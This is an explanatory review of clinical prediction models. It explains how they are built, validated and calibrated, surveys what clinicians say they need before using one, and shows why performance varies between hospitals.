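# What clinicians require of medical prediction models: validity, interpretability and the choice of predictors

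## What is a clinical prediction model, and why are so few used?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that combines several facts about a patient into an estimated probability of a health outcome. It is also called a risk model or risk score. For example, the Nottingham Prognostic Index combines the size of a breast tumour, its grade and the number of lymph nodes involved into a score that relates to the patient's chance of survival. Each fact in the formula is a predictor (or "feature" in machine learning papers), and any characteristic the developers considered before settling on the formula is a candidate predictor. Some models are so ordinary that hardly anyone thinks of them as models. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) gives the Apgar score for newborn babies as an example.

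A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient already has a condition, such as a blocked coronary artery in someone with chest pain. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event, usually within a stated period, such as death within 14 days of a head injury. The arithmetic can be identical, but a reference test can confirm or rule out a diagnosis within hours or days, whereas a ten-year prognosis takes ten years to check.

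An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that developers want to predict a heart attack within five years from age and diabetes, and that logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives them this formula:

log-odds = −5 + 0.04 × age in years + 0.7 if the patient has diabetes

The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The intercept, −5, is the log-odds when every predictor is zero. For a 70-year-old with diabetes, the log-odds are −5 + 2.8 + 0.7 = −1.5. The risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(log-odds)), here 1 / (1 + e^1.5), which is 0.18, or 18%. A 70-year-old without diabetes has log-odds of −2.2 and a risk of 10%. Diabetes doubles the odds at every age in this model, but the increase in risk depends on the patient's risk without diabetes. It is 8 percentage points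 at age 70 and about 3 at age 40.

Software uses data from past patients, called the development data, to find the intercept and weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Machine-learning methods also use facts about a patient to estimate a risk, but they replace the simple sum with a more complex calculation. A random forest, for instance, pools the results of many decision trees.

### How to describe a model's performance

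Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the C statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). For a model that predicts heart attacks, the C statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have one than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

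Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 18%, about 18 should have the heart attack. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If the intercept above were −4 instead of −5, every patient would keep the same place in the ranking and the C statistic would not change, but the 70-year-old with diabetes would have a predicted risk of 38%. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe a hypothetical model with an excellent AUC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to the predicted risk of everyone at low risk, so that a patient whose true risk is 0.1% crosses a 10% threshold for treatment. Calibration can also worsen over time. EuroSCORE, a 1999 model for deaths in hospital after heart surgery, consistently overestimated mortality in data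 from 2001 to 2011, and the error grew over the period, according to *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024).

Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the development data, which makes the model perform worse in new patients. For example, if eight of 60 patients died and five of those eight happened to arrive on a Tuesday, developers who let software choose from 50 candidate predictors may get a model that uses Tuesday arrival to predict death. The risk is greatest when there are many candidate predictors and few patients.

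Validation is how developers find this out. In internal validation, they test the model on data from the same source, for example by building it on 700 randomly chosen patients from a hospital and testing it on the other 300. In external validation, the finished model is tested on patients from another place or a later time. Steyerberg and colleagues consider the random split weak because the two groups differ only by chance. External validation is a harder test, and the results vary a good deal. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026) reviews models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery. The AUROC of one, a random forest, fell from 0.78 internally to 0.60 externally, while another model's barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. A fall as large as the random forest's may reflect overfitting, differences between the new patients and the old ones, or both.

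Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into a prediction. A reader with a calculator can retrace the 18% above and see what diabetes contributed to it. Saelmans and colleagues' review includes a random forest with 9,614 inputs, and nobody can retrace its predictions by hand.

### From publication to use

Researchers publish new models much faster than they check old ones. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* that nearly 250,000 articles developing a model had appeared by 2024. Their search of two medical databases for 1995 to 2020 returned 5.7 million records. They screened a random 10,660 and found 222 articles that developed a model, 109 of them by regression. They scaled these counts up year by year, corrected for articles the search would miss, and arrived at about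 148,000 articles. The other 100,000 come from extending the trend back to 1950 and forward to 2024, so the total is less certain than the 148,000. The total may well be too low, since the search terms predate the popularity of machine learning. Only 37 of the 109 regression articles included the complete formula, without which other researchers can hardly test a model's calibration.

The same group followed up those 109 articles in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025). They searched for every later paper, up to early 2022, that cited one of the articles, and screened 5,821 records. Eighteen of the articles (17%) had a model that was externally validated after publication, and one had a model whose effect on care had been studied. The estimated chance of validation within ten years of publication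 was 16%, and of an impact study 1%. Articles that printed the full formula or another usable form of the model, such as a scoring chart, had about four times the rate of later validation, though the interval around that figure is wide.

The researchers also asked the developers whether clinicians had used the models in practice, outside research. Developers replied for 34 articles, and 17 reported such use, at a median of five sites. Only four of those 17 models had an external validation after publication and none had an impact study, so some models evidently reach patients without this testing. The share of all models that are used is almost certainly lower than half, because developers whose model had been adopted had more reason to answer and may overstate its use. But even if none of the 75 models without a reply had been used, 17 in 109 is still about one in six, roughly the same as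 the share of models that anyone validated.

Other counts of external validation range widely. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, cite a figure below 1% for 10,462 machine-learning algorithms. In intensive care, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, placed 24% of 1,263 studies at the stage of external validation; 25 studies (2%) had brought a model into a clinical setting, and none described one in routine practice. For models of survival in advanced cancer, the share is 46% in *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (2026). Much of this spread comes from differences in how the models and studies were counted. Eleven of the 35 validated cancer models entered that review only because someone had published a validation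 of them, which raises the percentage. Validation work also concentrates on a few popular models, and a single cancer index accounts for 16 of the studies.

Prediction models are common in hospitals, even though few published models are in use. Saelmans and colleagues found only 37 articles, describing 56 prognostic models, that reported putting a model into clinical use, but most hospitals that start using a model never write a paper about it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief based on a national survey, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive software built into their electronic health records in 2024. This includes software for billing and scheduling, but 92% of hospitals with predictive software used it in 2023 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness,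 and that share hardly changed in 2024. Four in five got models from the company that supplies their record system. Of hospitals with the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive software, compared with 50% of the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that what a hospital has bought strongly affects which models its doctors see, whatever the doctors think of them.

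### Wyatt and Altman's explanation

The best-known account of why doctors pass over most models predates nearly all of this evidence. Wyatt and Altman's *Prognostic models* (1995), a commentary in the *BMJ*, observed that journals published hundreds of prognostic models a year but that few, with exceptions such as the Glasgow coma scale, informed difficult decisions. It attributed this mainly to a lack of clinical credibility and a lack of evidence. Wyatt and Altman also considered simpler explanations. They granted that some models predict events of no clinical interest or deliver the prediction too late. But they noted that doctors do make prognoses, and that the evidence did not support the idea that doctors always predict better than a statistical model.

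Credibility came first because, as they saw it, doctors will hesitate to act on even a very accurate model unless they believe in it. They named five prerequisites:

- The developers should have tested all clinically relevant patient data for inclusion. It would be foolish, they wrote, to leave smoking history out of the variables screened for a model of heart attack.
- Doctors should find it simple to obtain the data, reliably, without undue expense and in time to guide the decision, particularly for the patients most likely to need a prediction.
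- Developers should try to avoid arbitrary thresholds in continuous measurements. A woman whose ulcerated melanoma is 3.9 mm thick is unlikely to have a very different prognosis from one whose melanoma measures 4 mm.
- Doctors should be able to see how the model is built, and its predictions should seem sensible to them. Wyatt and Altman gave a legal reason: only then would a court hearing a negligence claim treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary", someone who applies professional judgement to what a product delivers. They took this to require a correctly applied statistical method, and to make neural networks less suitable for clinical work.
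- Doctors should find the prediction simple to calculate. A printed decision tree would probably see more use than a model that needed data entry at a computer.

The first item requires developers to test every relevant predictor, but not to include every one. A heart-attack model without smoking could satisfy it if the developers had tested smoking as a predictor and found that it added nothing. The last item is the most outdated, since 35 of the 56 models in Saelmans and colleagues' review run inside the hospital's own information system.

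As evidence, Wyatt and Altman asked for accuracy, generality and effectiveness. An accurate model predicts at least as well as the doctors who would use it, with few false negatives and few false positives, and its probabilities match outcomes, so that 40% of patients given a 40% risk of death die. Its developers should show this in a test set with at least five to ten outcome events for each item of data in the model. Generality requires a separate test in another time and place, clear definitions of every input (such as whether "age" means age at first symptoms or at diagnosis) and a well-described group of patients, so that doctors can tell whom the model is for. For effectiveness, they wanted controlled trials of how giving doctors the predictions affects practice or patients, arguing that nobody would prescribe a drug on laboratory results alone.

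They concluded that, since only a handful of models met these standards, poor uptake might reflect "healthy scepticism of undocumented new technology". Doctors who ignored the models may have been behaving sensibly. But the commentary is an argument by a specialist in medical informatics and a specialist in statistics, who did not survey doctors or compare the uptake of models that met their conditions with the uptake of those that did not. The follow-up by Arshi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the part of this explanation about evidence. If doubts about generality kept doctors away, the models in use should mostly be validated ones, but 13 of the 17 had no external validation after publication. Validated models did have 2.7 times the odds of being used, but with so few models the data are compatible with anything from much lower odds to far higher ones.

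### Trust, use and justified use

Much writing about acceptance does not distinguish between a clinician saying she trusts a model, using it, and being right to use it. Surveys can measure whether she says she trusts it. Her use of it can be seen in her decisions, such as whether she orders a different test after seeing the predicted risk. Whether she is right to use it depends on facts about the model and her patients, which cannot be inferred from her opinion or habits.

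Clinicians' stated attitudes can differ from their behaviour in either direction. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a survey in which physicians used AI to review the literature and make clinical decisions despite concerns about its accuracy, although the survey covered AI tools in general, not risk scores specifically. Conversely, in the studies reviewed in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (2023), typically 60% of emergency physicians knew the Canadian CT Head Rule, which guides decisions about scanning after head injury, but only 32% reported using it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, warns that in experiments, too, reliance may change even when confidence does not.

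*MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision support, defines appropriate reliance as confidence that matches a system's actual reliability. Clinicians fall short of this when they accept wrong outputs or systematically dismiss the system. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, set a stricter standard. They define trusting an algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the checks on what makes it reliable, and they argue that none of regulatory clearance, adoption by a hospital or published performance is enough to warrant relying on its output for a particular patient. Applied strictly, this standard would seem to rule out much of ordinary medicine, because a doctor's own prognosis also rests on what happened to earlier patients. It is harder to dismiss their narrower point that a model's errors can affect a whole class of patients at once, in every hospital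 that runs it, and that an average performance figure will not reveal which class.

A prediction model can be widely used before there is good evidence that it works. Hundreds of American hospitals had deployed the Epic Sepsis Model. Hanhart and Zohar recount that when Wong and colleagues tested it externally, it reached an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

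## What do clinicians say they need before they use a model?

Wyatt and Altman set out what doctors would want from a model without asking any doctors, but other researchers have since asked them in interviews, focus groups and surveys. Clinicians name all three demands: accuracy in patients like theirs, a model they can follow, and the predictors they expect. They also want the model to be free, quick and easy to find, and these practical requirements tend to rank at or near the top when researchers compare them with the others.

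### Scores from Dutch breast cancer clinicians

The most detailed scores come from a Dutch survey. For *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Binuya, Linn and colleagues interviewed 16 breast cancer clinicians about what makes them start using a prediction model, then based a national online survey on the answers. Respondents scored each factor from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important). Of the 146 clinicians analysed, 137 used models, a few of them only rarely. Nearly all the users knew PREDICT, a free website that estimates a patient's survival after breast cancer surgery and how much further treatment would improve it.

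Among the 137 users, the median score was 9 for online access, free use, usefulness for clinical decisions, a clear statement of which patients the model is for, and reliable development data. Clearly defined predictors, external validation, discrimination, calibration and use by colleagues each scored 8. Agreement with the clinician's gut feeling scored 7. New biomarkers, such as tests of gene activity in the tumour, and integration into the electronic health record both scored 6. A mobile app scored lowest, at 5.

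Binuya and colleagues conclude that practical factors outweigh methodological rigour, but their scores support this only weakly. Free online access and external validation differ by one point, and reliable development data scored as high as free online access. Respondents could also rate every factor highly, and most factors scored 8 or 9. The scores therefore cannot show whether a clinician would choose a free model with poor calibration over a well-calibrated one that costs money.

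Clinicians in different kinds of hospital disagreed on four factors. The table gives the median scores of model users.

| Factor | General hospitals | General teaching hospitals | Academic centres | Radiotherapy centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement for tests the model needs | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Inclusion of new biomarkers | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Inclusion of Oncotype DX, a gene-expression test | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
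| Clear output for patients | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Clinicians in general hospitals scored new biomarkers as high as the whole sample scored external validation. Binuya and colleagues suggest that academic clinicians were more cautious because they were closer to the research still evaluating these markers. Clinicians in general hospitals also gave reimbursement the maximum score, so their wish for new tests probably depends on who pays for them. Scores also varied by profession, with nurse specialists giving the CE mark (the European certificate for medical devices) a median of 8 and radiation oncologists giving it 5.

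### Accurate for whom?

Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, interviewed 22 clinicians, 15 of them liver specialists, about a model that has caught on. The VOCAL-Penn score estimates the risk that a patient with cirrhosis will die or develop complications of liver failure after an operation, and it has more than 15,000 users a year. The researchers sorted the answers into five themes:

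- Efficiency: the model needs few inputs, converts units by itself and gives a result in under a minute.
- Accessibility: it is free, works on a phone, and sits in the record system or on a reference site that doctors already use.
- Transparency: clinicians can find out how the developers built and tested it, and its inputs have clear definitions.
- Accuracy: it does better than existing scores, and its performance holds up in external validation.
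- Generalisability: it suits the clinician's own patients, including groups who were scarce in the development data.

Khan and colleagues did not ask anyone to rank these themes, so their study cannot show which matters most. The interviews do show what clinicians mean by accuracy. One interviewee trusted the VOCAL-Penn score because it was more accurate than the older Mayo risk score, and another was more confident in it because it had been validated in other health systems. Some were worried because the developers had used data from US Veterans Affairs hospitals, whose patients are mostly men.

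Clinicians elsewhere also ask whether a model fits their own patients. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 Chinese physicians about AI that prescribes drugs, which takes over more of the doctor's job than a risk score does. Of these, 48% thought it important that developers use data from patients similar to their own, and 39% wanted validation in a Chinese cohort. Clinicians in the Netherlands worried about the age of the data. One told Binuya and colleagues that breast cancer models need at least ten years of follow-up, so their data come from patients treated a decade or more ago, and recurrences have since become much rarer.

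*Understanding clinical prediction models as 'innovations'* (Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, 2016) reports how 138 family doctors in north-west England ranked their top three barriers to using models. A first choice earned three points, a second two and a third one. Lack of time came first, and "Not relevant for use in all patients" was a close second, with 161 points out of a possible 414.

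None of these clinicians gave developers a numerical target. The Dutch interviewees mentioned discrimination and calibration, but they had no preferred statistic and named no minimum. Some clinicians did care which outcome a model predicts. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a survey of 64 doctors about a planned tool for discharge decisions, one respondent objected that the tool predicted readmission and death as a single outcome. This doctor would accept a high risk of readmission but not of death.

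### Expected and missing predictors

Familiar predictors can make clinicians trust a model more. One of Khan and colleagues' interviewees had confidence in the VOCAL-Penn score partly because "it includes the variables that I think would be relevant". Others distrusted one of its inputs, the ASA class, a grade of overall fitness for surgery that anaesthetists assign by judgement. A doctor who was not an anaesthetist described having to look up the definitions and wonder whether a patient was a two or a three. Two doctors could therefore enter different grades for the same patient and get different risks. British family doctors objected similarly to models that rely on symptoms reported by patients, who might exaggerate or forget. The VOCAL-Penn score still spread widely, so a distrusted input does not necessarily prevent adoption.

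Complaints about missing predictors come from different settings. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) lists the perception "that important predictors are missing" as a known barrier, alongside a lack of face validity. The list does not indicate how common or serious each barrier is. Brown and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how much this one matters in family practice, where "do not include all risk factors" came fifth among the barriers, with 92 points. Some of the Dutch interviewees also found predictors missing from PREDICT.

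*Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) describes a small study in Bangladesh. Yesmin and colleagues built a model of risk in pregnancy from a public dataset of 1,014 records containing age, blood pressure, blood sugar, temperature and heart rate. They added an artificial score for access to healthcare in each region, which became the model's most influential predictor. They then showed 14 clinicians three example cases each and asked what was missing. The clinicians named previous pregnancies and complications, gestational age, the baby's heart rate and ultrasound findings, and trends over time. Obstetric history and gestational age were not in the dataset, so the model could not use them. In 23 of the 42 responses, the clinicians were willing to trust the explained prediction in practice. Yesmin and colleagues believe that the missing obstetric data reduced confidence,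 but they did not test a version that included them.

Information that clinicians find missing from a model can sometimes be shown next to its score instead of being added to its formula. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors in two Brisbane hospitals about an early warning score. The software turns a patient's current vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 8 or more, and staff must call a doctor or an emergency team at higher scores. The interviewees also wanted to see the patient's diagnoses, medication and earlier readings. A junior doctor described a patient whose systolic blood pressure was normally 95. When it fell to 89, below the alert threshold of 90, the nurse had to call in the middle of the night, although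 everyone knew that the patient's pressure was always low. Seeing the earlier readings next to the score would have helped the doctor interpret it, and Blythe and colleagues recommend easy access to such data, but preventing the call would have required a different threshold for this patient.

Clinicians want more predictors, but they also want models that are quick to use. Khan and colleagues' interviewees wanted inputs to be few as well as relevant, and one British family doctor complained that many scores are not both usable and comprehensive. Software can reduce this conflict by filling in inputs from the patient's record, but only if someone has recorded them.

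### How much do clinicians want to understand?

What clinicians say they need depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, more than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace the steps an algorithm had taken. They could agree without giving up anything else, and the survey was about AI that helps with ethical decisions, where doctors may well expect more justification than for a risk score. When Brown and colleagues had family doctors pick three things that would help them use models, "transparency of the methods" got only 32 of a possible 414 points.

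Zhang and colleagues asked the same physicians both kinds of question. About 81% said they needed to know at least some technical details of a model's development before deciding whether to adopt it. But when the physicians ranked five attributes from 1 (most important) to 5, transparency came last, with an average rank of 3.8, and explainability was only slightly higher, at 3.5. These answers are compatible, because a doctor may want an explanation but want other things more. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists judging a model's output likewise ranked its performance first, its confidence in the result second and the quality of its explanation third.

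Clinicians also differ in what they mean by understanding a model. Few of the Dutch interviewees needed to know the algorithm or the statistics behind it. The interviewees wanted to know which predictors the model used, how its developers had defined them, which patients it was for and what its output meant. One said they didn't need to examine the statistics behind a tool that many doctors use, but refused to use a tool that had not been validated in patients under twenty. Binuya and colleagues suspect that clinicians see checking the statistics as a job for statisticians and leading experts.

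The Brisbane clinicians wanted more than this. Nurses who had been trained on the early warning score complained that nobody in the hospital seemed to understand how it was calculated. Doctors wanted to see how much each vital sign raised or lowered the score, and to change a threshold and watch the result. The difference may arise because an oncologist can consult PREDICT when it seems useful and ignore it otherwise, whereas a nurse in Brisbane has to act on a score whether or not it makes sense to her. The Brisbane doctors would also have preferred a probability, while the nurses cared more about advice on what to do at each score.

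Simple models appeal to clinicians partly because they resemble scores that doctors already know. AgentScore, a system described in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), produces short checklists of yes-or-no rules, each worth one point. A language model proposes the rules, and other software tests them on patient data. Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four of these checklists with scores from FasterRisk, an existing method whose rules can carry different numbers of points. They judged the AgentScore checklist closer to the reasoning in clinical guidelines in 85% of comparisons and easier to use at the bedside in 71%, and they would rather deploy it in 81%.

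The researchers told the clinicians to assume that both scores predicted equally well, so these preferences don't show how much accuracy anyone would give up for a simpler score. They also cannot show whether the clinicians liked the equal points or the rules themselves. Each percentage is based on 72 comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests because the same 18 clinicians made four comparisons each. When asked for an overall preference, 67% of the clinicians chose AgentScore, 6% chose FasterRisk and 28% had none.

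### When convenience comes first

British family doctors have about ten minutes for a consultation, and in a survey by Brown and colleagues, lack of time topped their list of barriers with 163 points. Poor integration with the patient's record came third, with 147. Both scored well above missing risk factors. Among the enablers, speed got 126 points, about four times as many as transparency. The survey listed no barrier or enabler about validation, so its results can't be used to compare the importance of accuracy and time to doctors. The closest option, that a model should "ensure good treatment decisions", came first among the enablers with 133.

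In Zhang and colleagues' survey, expediency (average rank 1.9) and proven efficacy (2.0) were nearly tied, and explainability ranked far lower. Most respondents (61%) said that an expedient model must be part of the clinical workflow, and about half said that it should shorten their working hours without making care worse.

Clinicians therefore preferred convenience to explanation in both surveys that made them choose, and to a complete set of predictors in the only survey that offered that option. The Dutch scores come closest to putting convenience above all three demands, but its lead was only one point, and reliable development data tied with it. None of these surveys shows clinicians clearly preferring a convenient model to an accurate one.

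Convenience means different things in different places. Family doctors in England and liver specialists in Khan and colleagues' study wanted models built into the record system. Dutch breast cancer clinicians rated this only 6 out of 10. One could open a website within seconds, another liked entering the values by hand and trying out different ones, and a third feared that colleagues would treat a number in the record as the truth. In Bangladesh, seven of the 14 clinicians named internet connections as a barrier and seven named integration with existing systems, while only two named trust.

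### What clinicians say and what they do

Most of these respondents were already interested in models. Binuya and colleagues recruited clinicians who said they were familiar with prediction models. Only nine never used them, too few to compare properly with the users. All nine knew PREDICT, the best-known model, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain why they used none. The radiologists among them considered models less relevant to their work, and some thought that guidelines made models redundant. Making a model more accurate or transparent would not address these reasons, because they concern whether a clinician needs a model at all.

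The other samples also have biases. Brown and colleagues sent their survey to 956 trainers and trainees, and 14% replied, most of whom had left medical school within the previous five years. All the Bangladeshi clinicians had under five years' experience. Mahmud, one of the three researchers who studied opinions of the VOCAL-Penn score, had led its development, which may have made interviewees more polite about it. Interviews with 15 or 20 people can reveal demands that nobody had thought of, but not how common those demands are among clinicians.

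Even candid answers may not predict how clinicians behave. The Dutch clinicians rated agreement with gut feeling a middling 7, but the doctors in Brown and colleagues' focus groups described dropping models that contradicted theirs. One trainee described doing this with the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the leg. Some elderly patients with chronically swollen legs would always score 3, so the trainee did not write the score down when a clot seemed unlikely. When doctors referred patients to hospital, they usually mentioned a score that supported the referral and often left out one that did not. Two-thirds of the doctors surveyed thought that family doctors could regularly predict better than a model.

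Reassurance is also a common theme in *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* (Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies of clinicians' views in stroke, head injury and other acute neurological care. In six of the studies, clinicians valued models for confirming their own judgement. Only better communication with patients and families came up more often, in nine. But a model that always agreed with its users would reassure them and be of no use. Clinicians may therefore underrate the influence of gut feeling when asked about it directly. Even if a model had everything they rated highly, they might still ignore it when it could have changed a decision.

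Clinicians also use models they would not have chosen. Nearly all the doctors in Brown and colleagues' focus groups said their use of models depended on whether a guideline, a local policy or the national payment scheme required it. One used several scores, probably only because guidance called for them. In Brisbane, the early warning score was compulsory, and staff acted on it despite their complaints about missing information and unclear arithmetic. In such cases, usage figures reveal little about what clinicians want, because they reflect what the organisation requires.

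The Ottawa ankle rule, which helps doctors decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, shows how hard it is to infer behaviour from surveys. Cowley and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Canadian and British emergency clinicians reported using the rule frequently. Earlier research had found that it reduced X-rays, but when other researchers promoted it through a broad educational programme, clinicians' use of ankle X-rays did not change. The survey and the programme may have reached different people, so these results do not contradict each other. They suggest that publicity alone is not enough to change practice, even when a rule is popular and supported by evidence.

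None of these interview and survey studies directly tested whether meeting a given demand affects uptake, by comparing models that meet it with otherwise similar models that do not. Only five of the 15 studies in Hu and colleagues' review evaluated a model that clinicians had put into use. Arshi and colleagues' follow-up of published models came closest to a direct test, but its estimate for external validation was too imprecise to show whether validation affects uptake.

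Zhang and colleagues found a link between physicians' experience with medical AI and what they demand of it. They divided respondents into "optimists" and "pragmatists" according to their answers, and physicians who used medical AI a lot had about three times the odds of being optimists. Among optimists, 13% strongly insisted that AI explain its prescriptions, compared with 22% of pragmatists. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether experience makes doctors less insistent on explanations or whether doctors who care less about explanations start using AI sooner.

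## What shows that a model is accurate for a clinician's own patients?

Clinicians ask for validated models, but developers may call a model validated whether they tested it on 200 of their own patients or on thousands in other countries. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes the word as arguably misleading, because it suggests approval when it means only that someone has tested the model. Clinicians also need to know which patients were in the test and how closely the predictions matched the patients' actual outcomes.

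### From the development data to the ward

The easiest test is to run a model on the same patients whose data were used to build it. The result, called apparent performance, usually overstates the model's accuracy because its weights were fitted to those patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built models from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten that were random noise. The model built on all the data had a C statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent C statistic ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 and was usually too high, but the overestimate was negligible in very large samples.

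For internal validation, Collins and colleagues advise against a random split of the data, because it leaves fewer patients for building the model and often too few for testing it. Developers can also repeat the split until they like the result. Two other methods use all the patients for both purposes:

- In cross-validation, developers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every group has served as the test.
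- In bootstrapping, they draw patients at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. They build a model on this sample and compare its performance there with its performance in the original data. After a few hundred repetitions, they subtract the average difference, called the optimism, from the apparent performance. If the apparent C statistic is 0.80 and the optimism is 0.05, the corrected figure is 0.75.

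Both methods reveal overfitting, provided the developers repeat every step each time, including the choice of predictors. Neither can show how well the model will perform in a hospital that contributed no data.

Developers with data from several hospitals can use internal-external validation to get some idea of whether a model will be accurate for a clinician's own patients. They build the model on data from all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. The spread of the results shows how much performance varies between hospitals, although those that take part in research may differ from those that do not.

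*Developing clinical prediction models* recommends that external validation be done by people who did not develop the model, and notes that testing in more diverse settings reveals more about where it works. A single external validation covers only one group of patients at one point in time.

Finally, a hospital can test a model on its own patients by storing the predictions without showing them to staff, then comparing them with what happened. This comes closest to showing whether the model is accurate for a clinician's own patients. The comparison is harder to interpret once staff can see the predictions, because if doctors treat the patients at high risk and prevent some of the outcomes, an accurate model will seem to overestimate risk.

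### Measuring calibration

The C statistic measures only how well a model ranks patients. To check the predicted risks, researchers draw a calibration plot, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the outcome on the vertical axis. Each patient either has the outcome or does not, so researchers estimate the frequency by grouping patients with similar predictions or drawing a smooth curve through the data. If the predictions are right at every level of risk, the curve follows the diagonal. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the model overestimates risk.

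Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of an outcome for each of 1,000 patients at a hospital. The expected number of outcomes is 200, but only 120 occur, so the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (the O:E ratio) is 120/200, or 0.6. The predictions are easiest to correct in log-odds. A risk of 20% has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, and a risk of 12% has log-odds of ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.992. Subtracting about 0.61 from the log-odds therefore lowers the predicted risk to 12%.

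In a regression model, the hospital can do this by lowering the intercept by 0.61, which also changes the predictions for all other patients. A risk of 50% becomes 35%, and a risk of 5% becomes 2.8%. The ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the C statistic. The 1,000 patients all had the same prediction, so their outcomes cannot show whether the correction is right for patients with a predicted risk of 5% or 50%.

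Two numbers summarise a calibration plot. The calibration intercept is the amount to add to everyone's log-odds so that predictions are right on average. In the example it is −0.61, and ideally it is 0. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme. It is *b* in this formula:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds

The ideal slope, *b*, is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, which is typical of overfitting. If the intercept, *a*, is 0 and *b* is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. To find the intercept on its own, analysts fix *b* at 1.

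*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a model for deaths in hospital from covid-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, the model ranked patients fairly well (C statistic 0.77), but its predictions were too high (O:E ratio 0.65) and far too extreme (slope 0.50). The results also varied so much that the O:E ratio in a new place could plausibly be from 0.23 to 1.89. A correction that suited the average hospital would therefore make predictions worse in some others.

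Small validation studies can mislead. With 120 outcomes in 1,000 patients, the true frequency is probably between 10% and 14%, so the model's prediction of 20% is clearly too high. With 6 outcomes in 50 patients, the observed frequency is also 12%, but the true one could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, so the model might be perfectly calibrated. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, usually those who have the outcome. A hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis therefore needs roughly 3,300 to 6,700 admissions. A family practice testing a five-year prediction for an outcome that affects 12% of patients needs to follow more than 800 patients for five years.

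### Why performance changes between places and over time

Differences between patients, known as case mix, affect both discrimination and calibration. A model that uses age can easily rank a mixture of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds, but it will rank patients less well if they are all about 70. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher C statistic at the cancer centres.

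Case mix can also make a model look worse than it is. When researchers externally validated 104 models for cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials, the median C statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64. Trial participants tend to resemble one another, and adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the fall.

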